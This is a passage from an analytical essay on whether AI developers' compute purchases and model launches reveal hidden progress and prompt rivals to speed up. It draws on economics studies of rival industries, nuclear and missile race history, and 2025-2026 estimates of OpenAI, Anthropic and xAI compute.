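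Experiments should also vary what heavy spending reveals about a player. In one version, heavy spending would pay off mainly for players with a breakthrough. In another, it would also bring in money from customers, so players without a breakthrough would often spend heavily too. A purchase should change a rival's beliefs much less in the second version, as in the earlier example of Alder's cluster. If players sped up equally in both, they would be reading too much into ordinary purchases.

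Players would also need separate choices about spending and precautions. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, the only way to go faster was to take more risk, so players couldn't respond to a rival by just buying more compute. With both choices, the experimenter could see whether players who saw a rival spend more would match it, cut their precautions or carry on as before.

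## Evidence from other industries and from arms races

Companies in some older industries see far more of each other's plans than AI developers do. American carmakers have long told a trade journal how many cars they intend to build, and paper companies announce new capacity before they commit to it. Economists can then check what rivals did next. However, most of this research measures how much companies produced or spent, not how soon they finished their projects.

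### When rivals publish their plans and accounts

*Ward's Automotive Reports* published American carmakers' monthly production plans up to six months ahead, and later revisions to them. Doyle and Snyder (1999), in *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry*, compared the plans with what General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors built between 1965 and 1995. The plans were not binding, but those made a month ahead were on average only 1% to 4% above actual production. When one company announced a large plan or raised an earlier one, its rivals tended to raise their own plans and build more cars. Ford and General Motors responded to each other this way, as did Ford and Chrysler, but General Motors and Chrysler did not respond to each other.

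If a company announced a low production plan, its rivals cut back, but if a strike stopped its factories, its rivals built more than they had planned. Doyle and Snyder argue that this is because a plan contains information about demand for cars in general, while a strike affects only the company that has it.

By the same reasoning, if Birch thinks Alder signed its chip contract because customers want more AI, Birch should expand too. If it thinks Alder has a private breakthrough, it should expect to lose customers and may cut back. Oddly, Birch would then speed up most after a purchase from which it learned nothing about Alder's hidden models. This reasoning assumes that the companies sell similar products and choose how much to supply. In a race for a single prize, Birch might respond to a breakthrough by working harder.

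Companies respond to other companies' share prices in a similar way. *Information, Competition, and Investment Sensitivity to Peer Stock Prices* (2018) found that companies usually invest more when similar companies' share prices are high, but invest less when the company with the high price is an industry leader or a more threatening rival. The reduction is larger when the price contains more information about that particular company.

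In the paper industry, companies' responses to rivals' expansion plans depended on the number of competitors. *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (Christensen and Caves, 1997) examined which announced expansions companies later abandoned in eleven branches of the North American industry. Each unexpected project that rivals announced afterwards raised the estimated odds of abandonment by about 25%, or by about 63% when only projects in the same region were counted. But rivals' announcements made companies more likely to abandon projects only in the less concentrated branches, and made them more likely to finish in the others.

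Frontier AI is a concentrated industry, so the second result is more relevant. It suggests Alder's announcement could make Birch less willing to cancel a data centre it has already announced, which is a weaker response than building one sooner. The paper companies' record also shows that it is hard to know which announcements to believe. Companies with small market shares announced a disproportionate number of projects and abandoned more of them. Companies that had usually finished their earlier projects were not clearly more likely to finish the next one.

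Public companies must also disclose their capital and research spending and important contracts in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Steve Ballmer, the former head of Microsoft, has said he read these filings when he wanted to understand Amazon or Apple in depth. In *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment*, Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020) used the commission's server logs to see which rivals' filings companies downloaded between 2004 and 2015. They identified 579 of the downloading companies by their internet addresses.

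Companies that downloaded more of a rival's filings in one year tended to move closer to its rates of capital and research spending in the next, but their products tended to become less like the rival's. They seem to have copied how much the rival spent while looking for different things to spend it on. The odds that they would buy the rival the next year were also 55% to 61% higher when downloads were higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure varies.

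A company that moves its research spending closer to a rival's speeds up only if the rival was spending more. If it spends 20% of its revenue on research and moves towards a rival's 10%, it slows down. It is also unclear how much of the later investment was due to reading rivals' filings. Bernard and colleagues found that when the federal budget crisis of 2011 to 2013 reduced opportunities for government contractors, the contractors' downloads of rivals' filings fell by about 59% relative to other companies'. Companies therefore read more about their rivals when they have good opportunities to invest, and some would have invested without reading anything.

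### When rivals' research comes into view

Companies can learn how a rival's invention works from its patent application, while a financial filing shows how much the rival spends on research. Before late 2000, American applicants could keep an application secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish new applications 18 months after filing. Applicants who sought no foreign patents could opt out. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the requirement, arguing that it would harm inventors.

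Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 American applications with applications for the same inventions in Europe, where the 18-month rule already applied. They first estimated that the law brought publication forward by about two years, but revised this to about a year and a half in the version published in 2023.

After the change, later patents cited the American patents 14.7% more often over ten years, and the citations arrived 25% to 29% sooner. Overlap fell between very similar inventions and rose between distant but related ones. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. Inventors seem to have learned sooner that something had already been invented, and to have built on it instead of repeating it. Companies in the fields with the longest delays had the most to gain from earlier publication, and they raised their research spending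 by about 4% for every 16 months or so of extra gain. Hegde and colleagues calculate that this increase is comparable to the effect of raising the American tax credit for research from 20% to 26%.

Earlier publication also helped companies find inventions to license. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* reports that biomedical licensing deals came about ten months sooner after the law. But economists disagree about the law's overall effect on research. Some have found that companies innovated more when they could see their rivals' inventions and less when rivals could see theirs. One analysis found that research spending fell, especially at small companies.

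Even the favourable results concern technical information, which a chip contract doesn't contain. A published patent lets a rival skip work that someone else has already done. If Birch sees Alder's contract, it may want to go faster, but it learns nothing that makes its own research easier.

Companies can also learn from a rival's failure. Suppose a company can spend $100 million to continue testing a drug that has a 30% chance of earning $500 million. The expected profit is $50 million, so it continues. Then a rival's drug for the same disease fails, and success would now be worth $600 million because there is one fewer competitor. If the rival's drug targeted the disease in a different way, the chance of success stays at 30% and the expected profit rises to $80 million. But if both drugs targeted it in the same way, the failure might cut the chance of success to 15%. The company should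 then stop, because it would expect to lose $10 million.

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) measured these effects in drug projects that were in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. After a rival using the same technology failed, companies dropped their own projects at a 23% higher rate. If the rival was also pursuing the same disease market, the rate more than doubled. When a rival failed in the same market with a different technology, there was no effect on average, though companies with few competitors became less likely to drop their projects.

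Two similar drugs can also fail for the same reason without either company learning from the other. Krieger ran several checks for this and concluded that it didn't explain the results. By his rough calculation, companies that learned from rivals' failures avoided 1,683 quarters of phase II trials, or 3.7% of the total, which freed more than $2 billion for other uses. Companies with projects in the final stage of trials responded less to any kind of news about competitors.

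AI developers rarely learn about their rivals' failures. A drug company's trials and their outcomes are usually public, but an AI developer whose training run fails can choose not to release the model. Rivals therefore see the successes, which are most likely to encourage them to copy an approach, and miss much of the news that would lead them to drop it.

### The race against a German bomb

During the Second World War, the United States and its allies built an atomic bomb partly because they thought Germany might build one first. They had only fragments of intelligence about German research. Preston (2017), in a Columbia University thesis, argues that uncertainty and fear of the worst case drove them to spy on the German work, impede it and try to finish first. Houghton, in a University of Maryland dissertation, writes that American officials believed the German project was significantly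 ahead of their own.

Germany had decided by the end of 1942 that an atomic bomb was unlikely to succeed, and it never organised a large industrial programme. The leaders of America's Manhattan Project still feared a German bomb, partly because the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg was working for Germany, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. His work there was reasonable evidence that Germany had the talent to build a bomb, but not that it was trying to. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the Manhattan Project was consuming 0.4% of America's GDP by 1944.

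General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence team called the Alsos Mission into Europe behind the advancing armies. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found a trove of papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg, according to HistoryNet. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. The mission went on to capture most of the leading German nuclear scientists, along with uranium ore and thousands of research documents, and by the spring of 1945 his conclusion was no longer in doubt.

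The Americans thus took almost two years to learn of Germany's decision, and they didn't stop when they found out. They tested a bomb in July 1945, eight months after Goudsmit's discovery and two months after Germany surrendered. By then they had built the factories, were close to success and were still at war with Japan. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, firms eventually stop if they see that a rival has stopped, but American leaders still saw a great deal to gain from continuing alone.

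It is harder to say whether the United States would have started without the German threat. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, was quoted in *Newsweek* in 1947 as saying that he would have done nothing to help if he had known Germany would fail. But he said this after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and other people made the decision to build. Fear of a German bomb clearly affected how urgently people worked, but the project's last months show that a race can continue after people stop believing in the threat that helped start it.

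American intelligence then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union's progress. The consensus was that the first Soviet bomb would probably come no earlier than 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

### The missile gap

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States had its own satellite programme, but President Eisenhower had underestimated Soviet progress and had not made speed a priority. Sputnik corrected his estimate and led him to prioritise speed, which sped up the American programme. The United States had a satellite in orbit by the end of January 1958.

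The missile race that followed rested on a large overestimate of Soviet missile numbers. That same October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. Khrushchev later acknowledged that he had been bluffing. But Sputnik had shown that Soviet rockets were good, which made his claims about their number easier to believe. The Air Force also had a reason to believe them, since it would get more missiles of its own if the threat was large.

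In 1961, satellite photographs helped American officials see how wrong the estimates of Soviet missiles were. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States was ahead by then, with 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

The United States nevertheless had more than 1,000 by 1965, so at least 96% of that force arrived after the correction. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the build-up to the belief that the United States was behind, and suggest that it might not have happened if both sides' capabilities had been public. This explanation fits the dates only if the mistaken belief had already started programmes that were hard to reverse. Officials may also have wanted a large force for other reasons.

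The correction could still have slowed the build-up, because without it the United States might have built even more. The photographs could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had deployed, but not how many it would deploy by 1965, which was what American planners ordering missiles in 1961 had to prepare for. Satellite estimates of AI data centres have the same limitation, and a developer's future plans depend partly on unreleased models, which satellites cannot observe.

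### How silence raises suspicion

The United States spent years guessing about German and Soviet progress on nuclear weapons. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models this kind of uncertainty. One state develops a bomb in two stages, while another watches and occasionally learns which stage the programme has reached. If the watching state would rather fight than let the programme succeed, it waits while the bomb seems far off and attacks when it thinks the programme is likely enough to have reached the second stage.

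Each year without news makes the watching state more suspicious, because the programme has had longer to advance. Suppose the state knows that the programme starts in the first stage, with a 20% chance each year of reaching the second and, once there, a 10% chance each year of producing a bomb, which everyone would notice. By Bas and Coe's formula, the state should put the chance that the programme has reached the second stage at 18% after one year without news, 59% after five and 80% after ten. If it attacks after five years, there is a 41% chance that the programme is still in the first stage and the war is what Bas and Coe call "mistaken".

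A rival's silence is less alarming if a programme that reached the second stage would soon produce a bomb. If the yearly chances are 10% for reaching that stage and 30% for then producing a bomb, the estimated chance that a silent rival is at the second stage never rises above 26%, because an advanced programme would probably have produced a bomb already. A quiet AI developer should likewise worry its rivals less if developers normally launch new models soon after building them. The longer developers normally wait to launch, the more consistent silence is with a large hidden lead.

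Good news can also mislead the watching state. When it learns that the programme is still in the first stage, its suspicion drops to zero and it goes back to waiting. The programme may then pass through the second stage before the next report arrives. This is one reason Bas and Coe find that better monitoring can sometimes encourage states to seek nuclear weapons.

There is some historical support for the model. Bas and Coe examined 219 cases, and Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises the results. In peacetime, the chance of a preventive attack was about 6% when intelligence estimates put the bomb less than four years away, and 1.9% when they put it further off. These percentages imply about a dozen attacks at most, so the difference is uncertain. But governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider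 an attack when a bomb seemed close. Estimates of a rival's progress therefore seem to have affected governments' decisions, though these were decisions about whether to attack the rival's programme, not how fast to run their own.

### Where AI differs

When the American government learned that a rival was weak, it needed another reason to continue. An AI company's paying customers already give it one, so learning that a rival is weak is even less likely to stop it than it was to stop the United States in 1944 or 1961. But companies also have options that rival superpowers lacked. Like the companies that downloaded each other's filings, they can develop a different kind of product or buy the competitor.

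AI developers also share many suppliers, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union built their missiles in separate factories, so a Soviet order for rocket engines didn't reduce the number available to the Americans. When Alder orders chips, Birch may have to wait longer for its own, so the order can slow Birch down even if it makes Birch want to go faster. A chip maker or cloud company that serves both developers also knows what each has ordered, and that information can spread through it.

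Imitation is also faster in AI than in drug development. Krieger points out that drug companies have little incentive to wait and see how a competitor fares, because patents are strong and trials take years. An AI developer can test a rival's model on the day it goes on sale and may be able to match it within months. This makes waiting more attractive to followers and a lead less valuable, but it also lets followers use what they learn almost immediately. Several generations of AI models could appear during an 18-month delay in publishing a patent.

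Frequent launches should also correct some mistakes sooner. If Birch believes that Alder has a huge hidden lead and Alder then launches an ordinary model, Birch has reason to doubt its estimate. The Allies had no comparable test of the German programme until they reached Strasbourg. However, Alder might be holding back a stronger model, and Birch may already have signed a chip contract that it can't cancel.

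## What compute purchases reveal, and how rivals respond

To build a data centre, a developer needs landlords, lenders, chip makers and local officials, most of whom leave public records that outsiders can use to estimate how much compute the developer has. The quality of its unreleased models is much harder to estimate.

### How outsiders estimate a rival's compute

Developers publish some of their compute figures themselves. When Anthropic announced a larger deal with Amazon in April 2026, it said it had secured up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity and was already using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

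Other companies' filings can be just as useful. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had to describe its important contracts when it prepared to go public. Its filing revealed that Anthropic would pay it about $1.25 billion a month for computing, and Anthropic confirmed the figure to Techopedia.

Loans also reveal capacity, because lenders want to know what they are financing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced about $15.2 billion of debt to five data centres for Anthropic, with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. Investors also committed about $35 billion for more than a gigawatt of chips for such data centres. An analyst who added the two gigawatt figures would count much of the capacity twice.

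Power permits and satellite images show what equipment a data centre has. xAI needed a permit from local officials for the gas turbines it runs at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Satellite images can show turbines and cooling equipment, which limit how much power the chips inside can use. But the images can't show who is using the chips, because Colossus would look much the same from above whether xAI or Anthropic was running it.

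Chip sales help analysts convert power into computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does this for OpenAI, starting from the 1.9 gigawatts (1,900 megawatts) that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that this figure covers only computing equipment. Otherwise, it covers the whole building, including cooling, and the equipment uses less. After allowing for this uncertainty, rounding and other errors, Epoch AI's central estimate of the equipment's power is 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 1,441 and 2,291.

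How much computing power OpenAI can get from 1,900 megawatts depends on which chips it has. An Nvidia H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. OpenAI could therefore run 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to do the work of 2.3 million. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, after a delay of up to two quarters for installation. It estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

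A second calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million. The two results are close, which makes a large error less likely. Estimates are rougher for developers inside bigger companies, because outsiders must guess how the parent company divides its chips. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI's interval is 1.01 million to 2.55 million.

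### What OpenAI told investors about Anthropic

OpenAI sent investors a memo on 8 April 2026, with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", that estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Tae Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that the memo also forecast that Anthropic would reach 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 a year later. OpenAI was planning to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030 and told investors that its lead was widening.

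OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic was gaining ground and considering a sale of shares, and it had just announced a more powerful model called Mythos. Epoch AI treats the 1.4 gigawatts as possibly biased for this reason. Other measures of the two companies in 2025 give different ratios:

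| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at the end of the year, from the memo | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 74% |
| Epoch AI's estimate in H100-equivalents, based on that power | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Reported cloud spending over the year | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% |

OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity is the highest of the three, which is odd if OpenAI was trying to make Anthropic look small. The spending figure may be lower because it covers the whole year, and Anthropic may have added most of its capacity towards the end. Anthropic also uses many of Amazon's and Google's chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's.

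Anthropic's disclosure about Amazon's chips provides a separate check on estimates of its computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that each Trainium2 chip uses 871 watts, so a million would use about 0.87 gigawatts. If they still made up half of Anthropic's capacity, as Epoch AI thinks they did at the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 1.7 gigawatts in April 2026. That fits well with the figure of 1.4 gigawatts about four months earlier, given how fast the company was growing.

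Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, revealed less about its compute than rivals might have hoped. It put Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $7.3 billion, a little above the reported figure, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) notes that it gave no capacity in gigawatts. The table of contractual obligations was blank in the first confidential version in June and, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), stayed blank until an amendment on 2 November.

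OpenAI's forecasts look weaker than its estimate for 2025. By May, some outside forecasters expected Anthropic and OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. In November, Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). That spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, so it is doubtful that OpenAI's lead was still widening.

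An analyst who converted Anthropic's whole third-quarter compute bill into chips at long-contract prices would overestimate how many chips it gained. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5 billion of the bill was for short-term compute, which costs significantly more than the same capacity under a long contract.

### From chips to models

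OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in total compute may overstate its lead in compute for developing models. The estimates for the end of 2025 give OpenAI 46% more compute than Anthropic. But OpenAI spent only about half of its 2025 compute budget on research and development. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 66% of its compute budget on training, research and internal use, and at most 27% on serving paying customers. If the estimates are right and each company's research share also applied to its chips at the end of 2025, OpenAI's lead in research compute was about 11%.

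An advantage that small could disappear if one company had better methods. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it looks for "compute multipliers", improvements that let it train the same model with fewer chips. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic explains that a fourfold multiplier lets it use 25 units of compute to train a model that would otherwise need 100. Outsiders can't observe a multiplier directly, and a fourfold error in estimating one would matter far more than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's chip counts.

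Companies also move compute between projects, so a rival that knew exactly how many chips Google had would still not know which model was getting them. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a late 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes Google co-founder Sergey Brin overriding the company's formal process to give compute to projects he thinks are important.

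Rivals may have learned more about Anthropic's hidden progress from one sentence in its November amendment than from its $895.4 billion of commitments. Rijo reports that the amendment added a warning that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The warning rested partly on internal estimates that outsiders couldn't see. It is also more credible than most talk, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a document. But companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thought this was.

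### Why purchases are a poor guide to belief

A compute purchase might reveal what a developer expects its models to do soon, even if it doesn't reveal what they can do now. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why he wasn't buying more compute. Amodei had a hunch that within a year or two AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Patel argued that if Amodei believed this, he should want the biggest data centre he could get.

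Amodei answered that he was much less sure when customers would pay for it. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic would have to order the compute long before the revenue arrived. It would go bankrupt if it committed to spending $1 trillion a year and its revenue reached only $800 billion, or if the growth came a year later than it expected.

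By this account, a developer that is very confident in its technology can still place a modest order. Birch would have been wrong to infer from a small order that Alder expected slow progress. Amodei's explanation was convenient for him, since Anthropic was spending less than some rivals and he wanted this to look prudent. But the reasoning holds for any developer that relies on revenue to pay for its chips. Google and Meta have other businesses that could cover the losses from a mistake, so their purchases may depend less on when AI revenue arrives.

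Seven months later, Anthropic looked less cautious, having signed $517 billion in compute deals in 11 months. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the deals to demand for Claude Code and Cowork, and says the company had not expected the demand. 龙's Chinese summary of that analysis, *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, adds that the deals covered at least 14.8 gigawatts. In December 2025, Anthropic had told investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029.

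Anthropic (2026) also cited growth in its customer base when it announced one of the largest deals, with Google and Broadcom, in April. But the deals it made in 2025 can't have been a response to unexpected demand in 2026. In November 2025, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, it committed $30 billion to Microsoft and announced a $50 billion plan for its own data centres, betting on future growth.

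Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The trillion-dollar bet that Amodei had ruled out was $1 trillion a year, whereas some of these payments run until 2045 and only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, so its near-term payments were roughly in line with the revenue it already had, as his February argument would suggest.

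The headline value of a contract can also be far larger than what the buyer has to pay. About 80% of the $518 billion that Anthropic expected to spend with six partners was non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the capacity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The main exception was its agreements with xAI. They were worth up to $120.5 billion in the October version of the filing, but either side could end them on 90 days' notice after short initial periods that ended in early 2027. Anthropic would then owe about $9 billion for the notice period, at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month.

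### The fast builder that became a landlord

xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days, and at the time it was the world's largest data centre. A rival might reasonably have concluded that xAI had an urgent use for so many chips. Less than two years later, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The site had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, close to half of what Epoch AI thinks xAI was using at the end of 2025.

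The rental doesn't prove that xAI's models had failed. WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports that SpaceX told investors it had enough capacity for both its own models and its customers'. xAI was also planning a large expansion of Colossus 2. But nobody could have learned from the speed of construction in 2024 which company's models would be running at Colossus in 2026, and even the people who built it didn't know. According to the Wall Street Journal, the deal began when Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown visited Elon Musk in late March because Claude Code's popularity was causing frequent outages.

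Many other projects never reach their announced size. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told the Journal that companies had cancelled "lots of things" they had announced, or built much less than they promised. He competes with the companies making the biggest announcements, and he gave no figures. But American communities blocked 45 data centre projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*.

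Rivals can misread both cancellations and purchases. A developer may lose a data centre site because a town objects to the noise and water use, even when its models are improving fastest, and rivals could mistake the cancellation for a sign of slowing progress. Purchases can also overstate a developer's plans. The Journal reports that some companies contract for more compute than they need because they don't trust every supplier to deliver. If Alder orders 3 gigawatts hoping to get 2, Birch will overestimate Alder's plans by half unless it knows that Alder ordered extra.

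In public, AI executives have tended to attribute rivals' compute purchases to good or bad judgement about demand. Amodei told Patel he had the impression that some competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet" and were buying compute because it "sounds cool". In its memo, OpenAI attributed Anthropic's smaller capacity to "short-sightedness". Neither company publicly treated the other's orders as evidence about an unreleased model. They might do so in private, but their public explanations are consistent with purchases being weak evidence of a breakthrough.

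### How rivals reacted to Colossus

Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, is the best-documented case of a compute project alarming competitors. In 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that a propeller plane had made several passes over the site while its passengers took photographs and videos. They noted the gas turbines and looked for clues about how xAI was cooling its servers. The speed of construction had caused anxiety and confusion among leaders at OpenAI and other rivals.

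The passengers worked for a data centre competitor, so the flight doesn't show that an AI developer was spying on xAI. In a newsletter item the same day, the reporter listed the flight among the tactics of "OpenAI and other artificial intelligence developers" who were scrambling to keep up, which suggests a closer link to AI developers than her main article does. In both accounts, the passengers were trying to learn how xAI had built the site so quickly. That information could help a competitor build faster, but it wouldn't reveal anything about xAI's models.

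There is some evidence that competitors tried to build faster after Colossus. Michael Thomas, whose company Cleanview tracks about 1,000 American data centres, told Latitude Media (2025) that Colossus had "shocked everybody". By his account, every data centre company called its contractors to ask how to work faster. This is one analyst's summary, and he gave no figures for construction times before and after Colossus.

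Attempts to build faster can also fail. In 2024, The Information reported growing concern that other new AI data centres would suffer from mistakes and missed deadlines, because companies were building clusters of unprecedented size with chips that needed several times more power than earlier ones.

OpenAI's capacity figures show no clear change in growth after Colossus opened. Capacity tripled in 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts, and grew by a factor of about 3.2 in 2025, the first full year after the opening. But the comparison is very imprecise because the figures are rounded. If 0.2 and 0.6 are each correct to within 0.05 gigawatts, capacity grew by a factor of between 2.2 and 4.3 in 2024. OpenAI had also presumably ordered some of its 2025 capacity before it knew about Colossus. It may still have responded to Colossus, and its growth might have slowed if it hadn't.

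Customer demand and power shortages would have led companies to build faster even without Colossus. But Colossus probably also showed rivals that a very large cluster could be ready within months. If so, it changed their beliefs about how quickly clusters could be built more than their beliefs about how good xAI's models were.

### Which mistake executives fear more

A developer that fears falling behind might match a rival's compute purchases without learning anything about the rival's models. When Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring substantially more than spending $300 billion, Patel replied that it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei conceded "some gain" but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He was unwilling, at least in public, to match an order he thought reckless.

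OpenAI took the opposite view in its memo, warning investors that too little compute would eventually limit a company's ability to improve its products and serve its customers. It presented its early purchases as an advantage. Since OpenAI had already made those purchases and wanted investors to approve of them, the memo is weak evidence of why it made them. In an interview about Anthropic's purchases, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, one speaker treated buying too much compute and buying too little as equally serious mistakes. The speaker said that buying too much puts a company out of business, while buying too little leaves it unable to serve its customers and no longer "at the frontier".

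That last remark does suggest some competitive pressure, since the frontier is by definition a comparison with rivals. Anthropic's registration statement also suggests it, as the blogger Zvi reads it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he concludes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to automate AI research. But an executive can hold this view without watching any particular purchase, just by assuming that competitors will keep improving.

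The timing also suggests that OpenAI's memo mocking Anthropic's capacity did not prompt Anthropic's buying. Brown visited Musk in late March, and Anthropic announced its Google and Broadcom deal on 6 April, two days before OpenAI sent the memo. But Anthropic already knew about OpenAI's much larger plans and may have been responding to those. OpenAI later raised its forecast of compute spending through 2030 from $665 billion to about $750 billion, after Anthropic's purchases but also after months of rising demand across the industry.

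It is no easier to tell whether the largest technology companies are responding to each other. In one week in spring 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all announced major increases in capital spending. Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) puts their combined plans for the year at about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. They could have been copying each other, but they had also seen the same surge in demand, and companies that report results quarterly tend to announce their plans at the same time. Bernard and colleagues could detect responses to rivals because they had more than a decade of data on hundreds of companies, whereas the few frontier developers have been buying compute on this scale for only a few years.

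Economists would learn more from an event that revealed one developer's purchases without changing demand or the supply of chips. SpaceX's filing came close, since it revealed the price of a deal that Anthropic had already announced. If rivals had revised their orders in the following weeks, and companies with no reason to watch Anthropic had not, the filing would be a plausible cause. But most of these orders are private, and companies negotiate them over months.

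### Buying faster and developing faster

Even if a rival's purchase leads a developer to buy more compute, the developer's models may not improve any sooner. New data centres take a year or more to build, so a purchase in late 2026 may not affect training until 2028. Some of the extra capacity may never be suitable for training large models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for existing sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts, which can serve customers but are too small for the biggest training runs.

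Extra research compute also has diminishing returns. Amodei told Patel that if a company raised the share of its compute used for training from 50% to 70%, the extra money might do more good serving customers or hiring engineers. By his reasoning, a developer could respond to a rival by buying 40% more research compute and finish its next model only slightly sooner. But the speedup could be much larger for a developer whose researchers are waiting for chips.

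Shortages can also cancel out the effect of spending more. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose by 60% in the year to late 2026, so a developer with a bigger budget may get no more chips. Meta considered giving some of its chips to Anthropic but decided against it. xAI sped up a rival by renting out Colossus, though this supplied compute rather than information.

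A rival couldn't tell from Anthropic's compute purchases whether Amodei was sincere when he called for pacing in September 2026. The company's commitments grew from at least $518 billion that month to $900.9 billion in November. Buying more compute is compatible with slowing development if Anthropic wants the chips for customers and safety research, or if it will slow down only when its competitors do. Zvi reads the registration statement as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

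The contracts could nevertheless make a later slowdown more expensive. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon for most of its agreed capacity even if it doesn't use it. If it slowed development and customers moved to a rival's better model, it would lose their revenue and still owe those payments. A developer that buys compute only to serve today's customers may therefore face pressure to keep releasing stronger models for years, whatever it learns about its rivals.

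## What launches reveal, and how rivals respond

Rivals learn far more about a developer's models by testing a new release than by studying a chip contract. But the developer may have a better model that it hasn't released. Rivals may speed up after a launch because they can copy the new model, regardless of what they now believe about its developer.

### What rivals can learn from a released model

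Rivals can start with the developer's own test results. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September with a *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. The report rates the model as equal to or slightly better than Claude Mythos 5.1 at AI research. It also says that Anthropic's internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development. Competitors couldn't have learned this second finding by testing the model.

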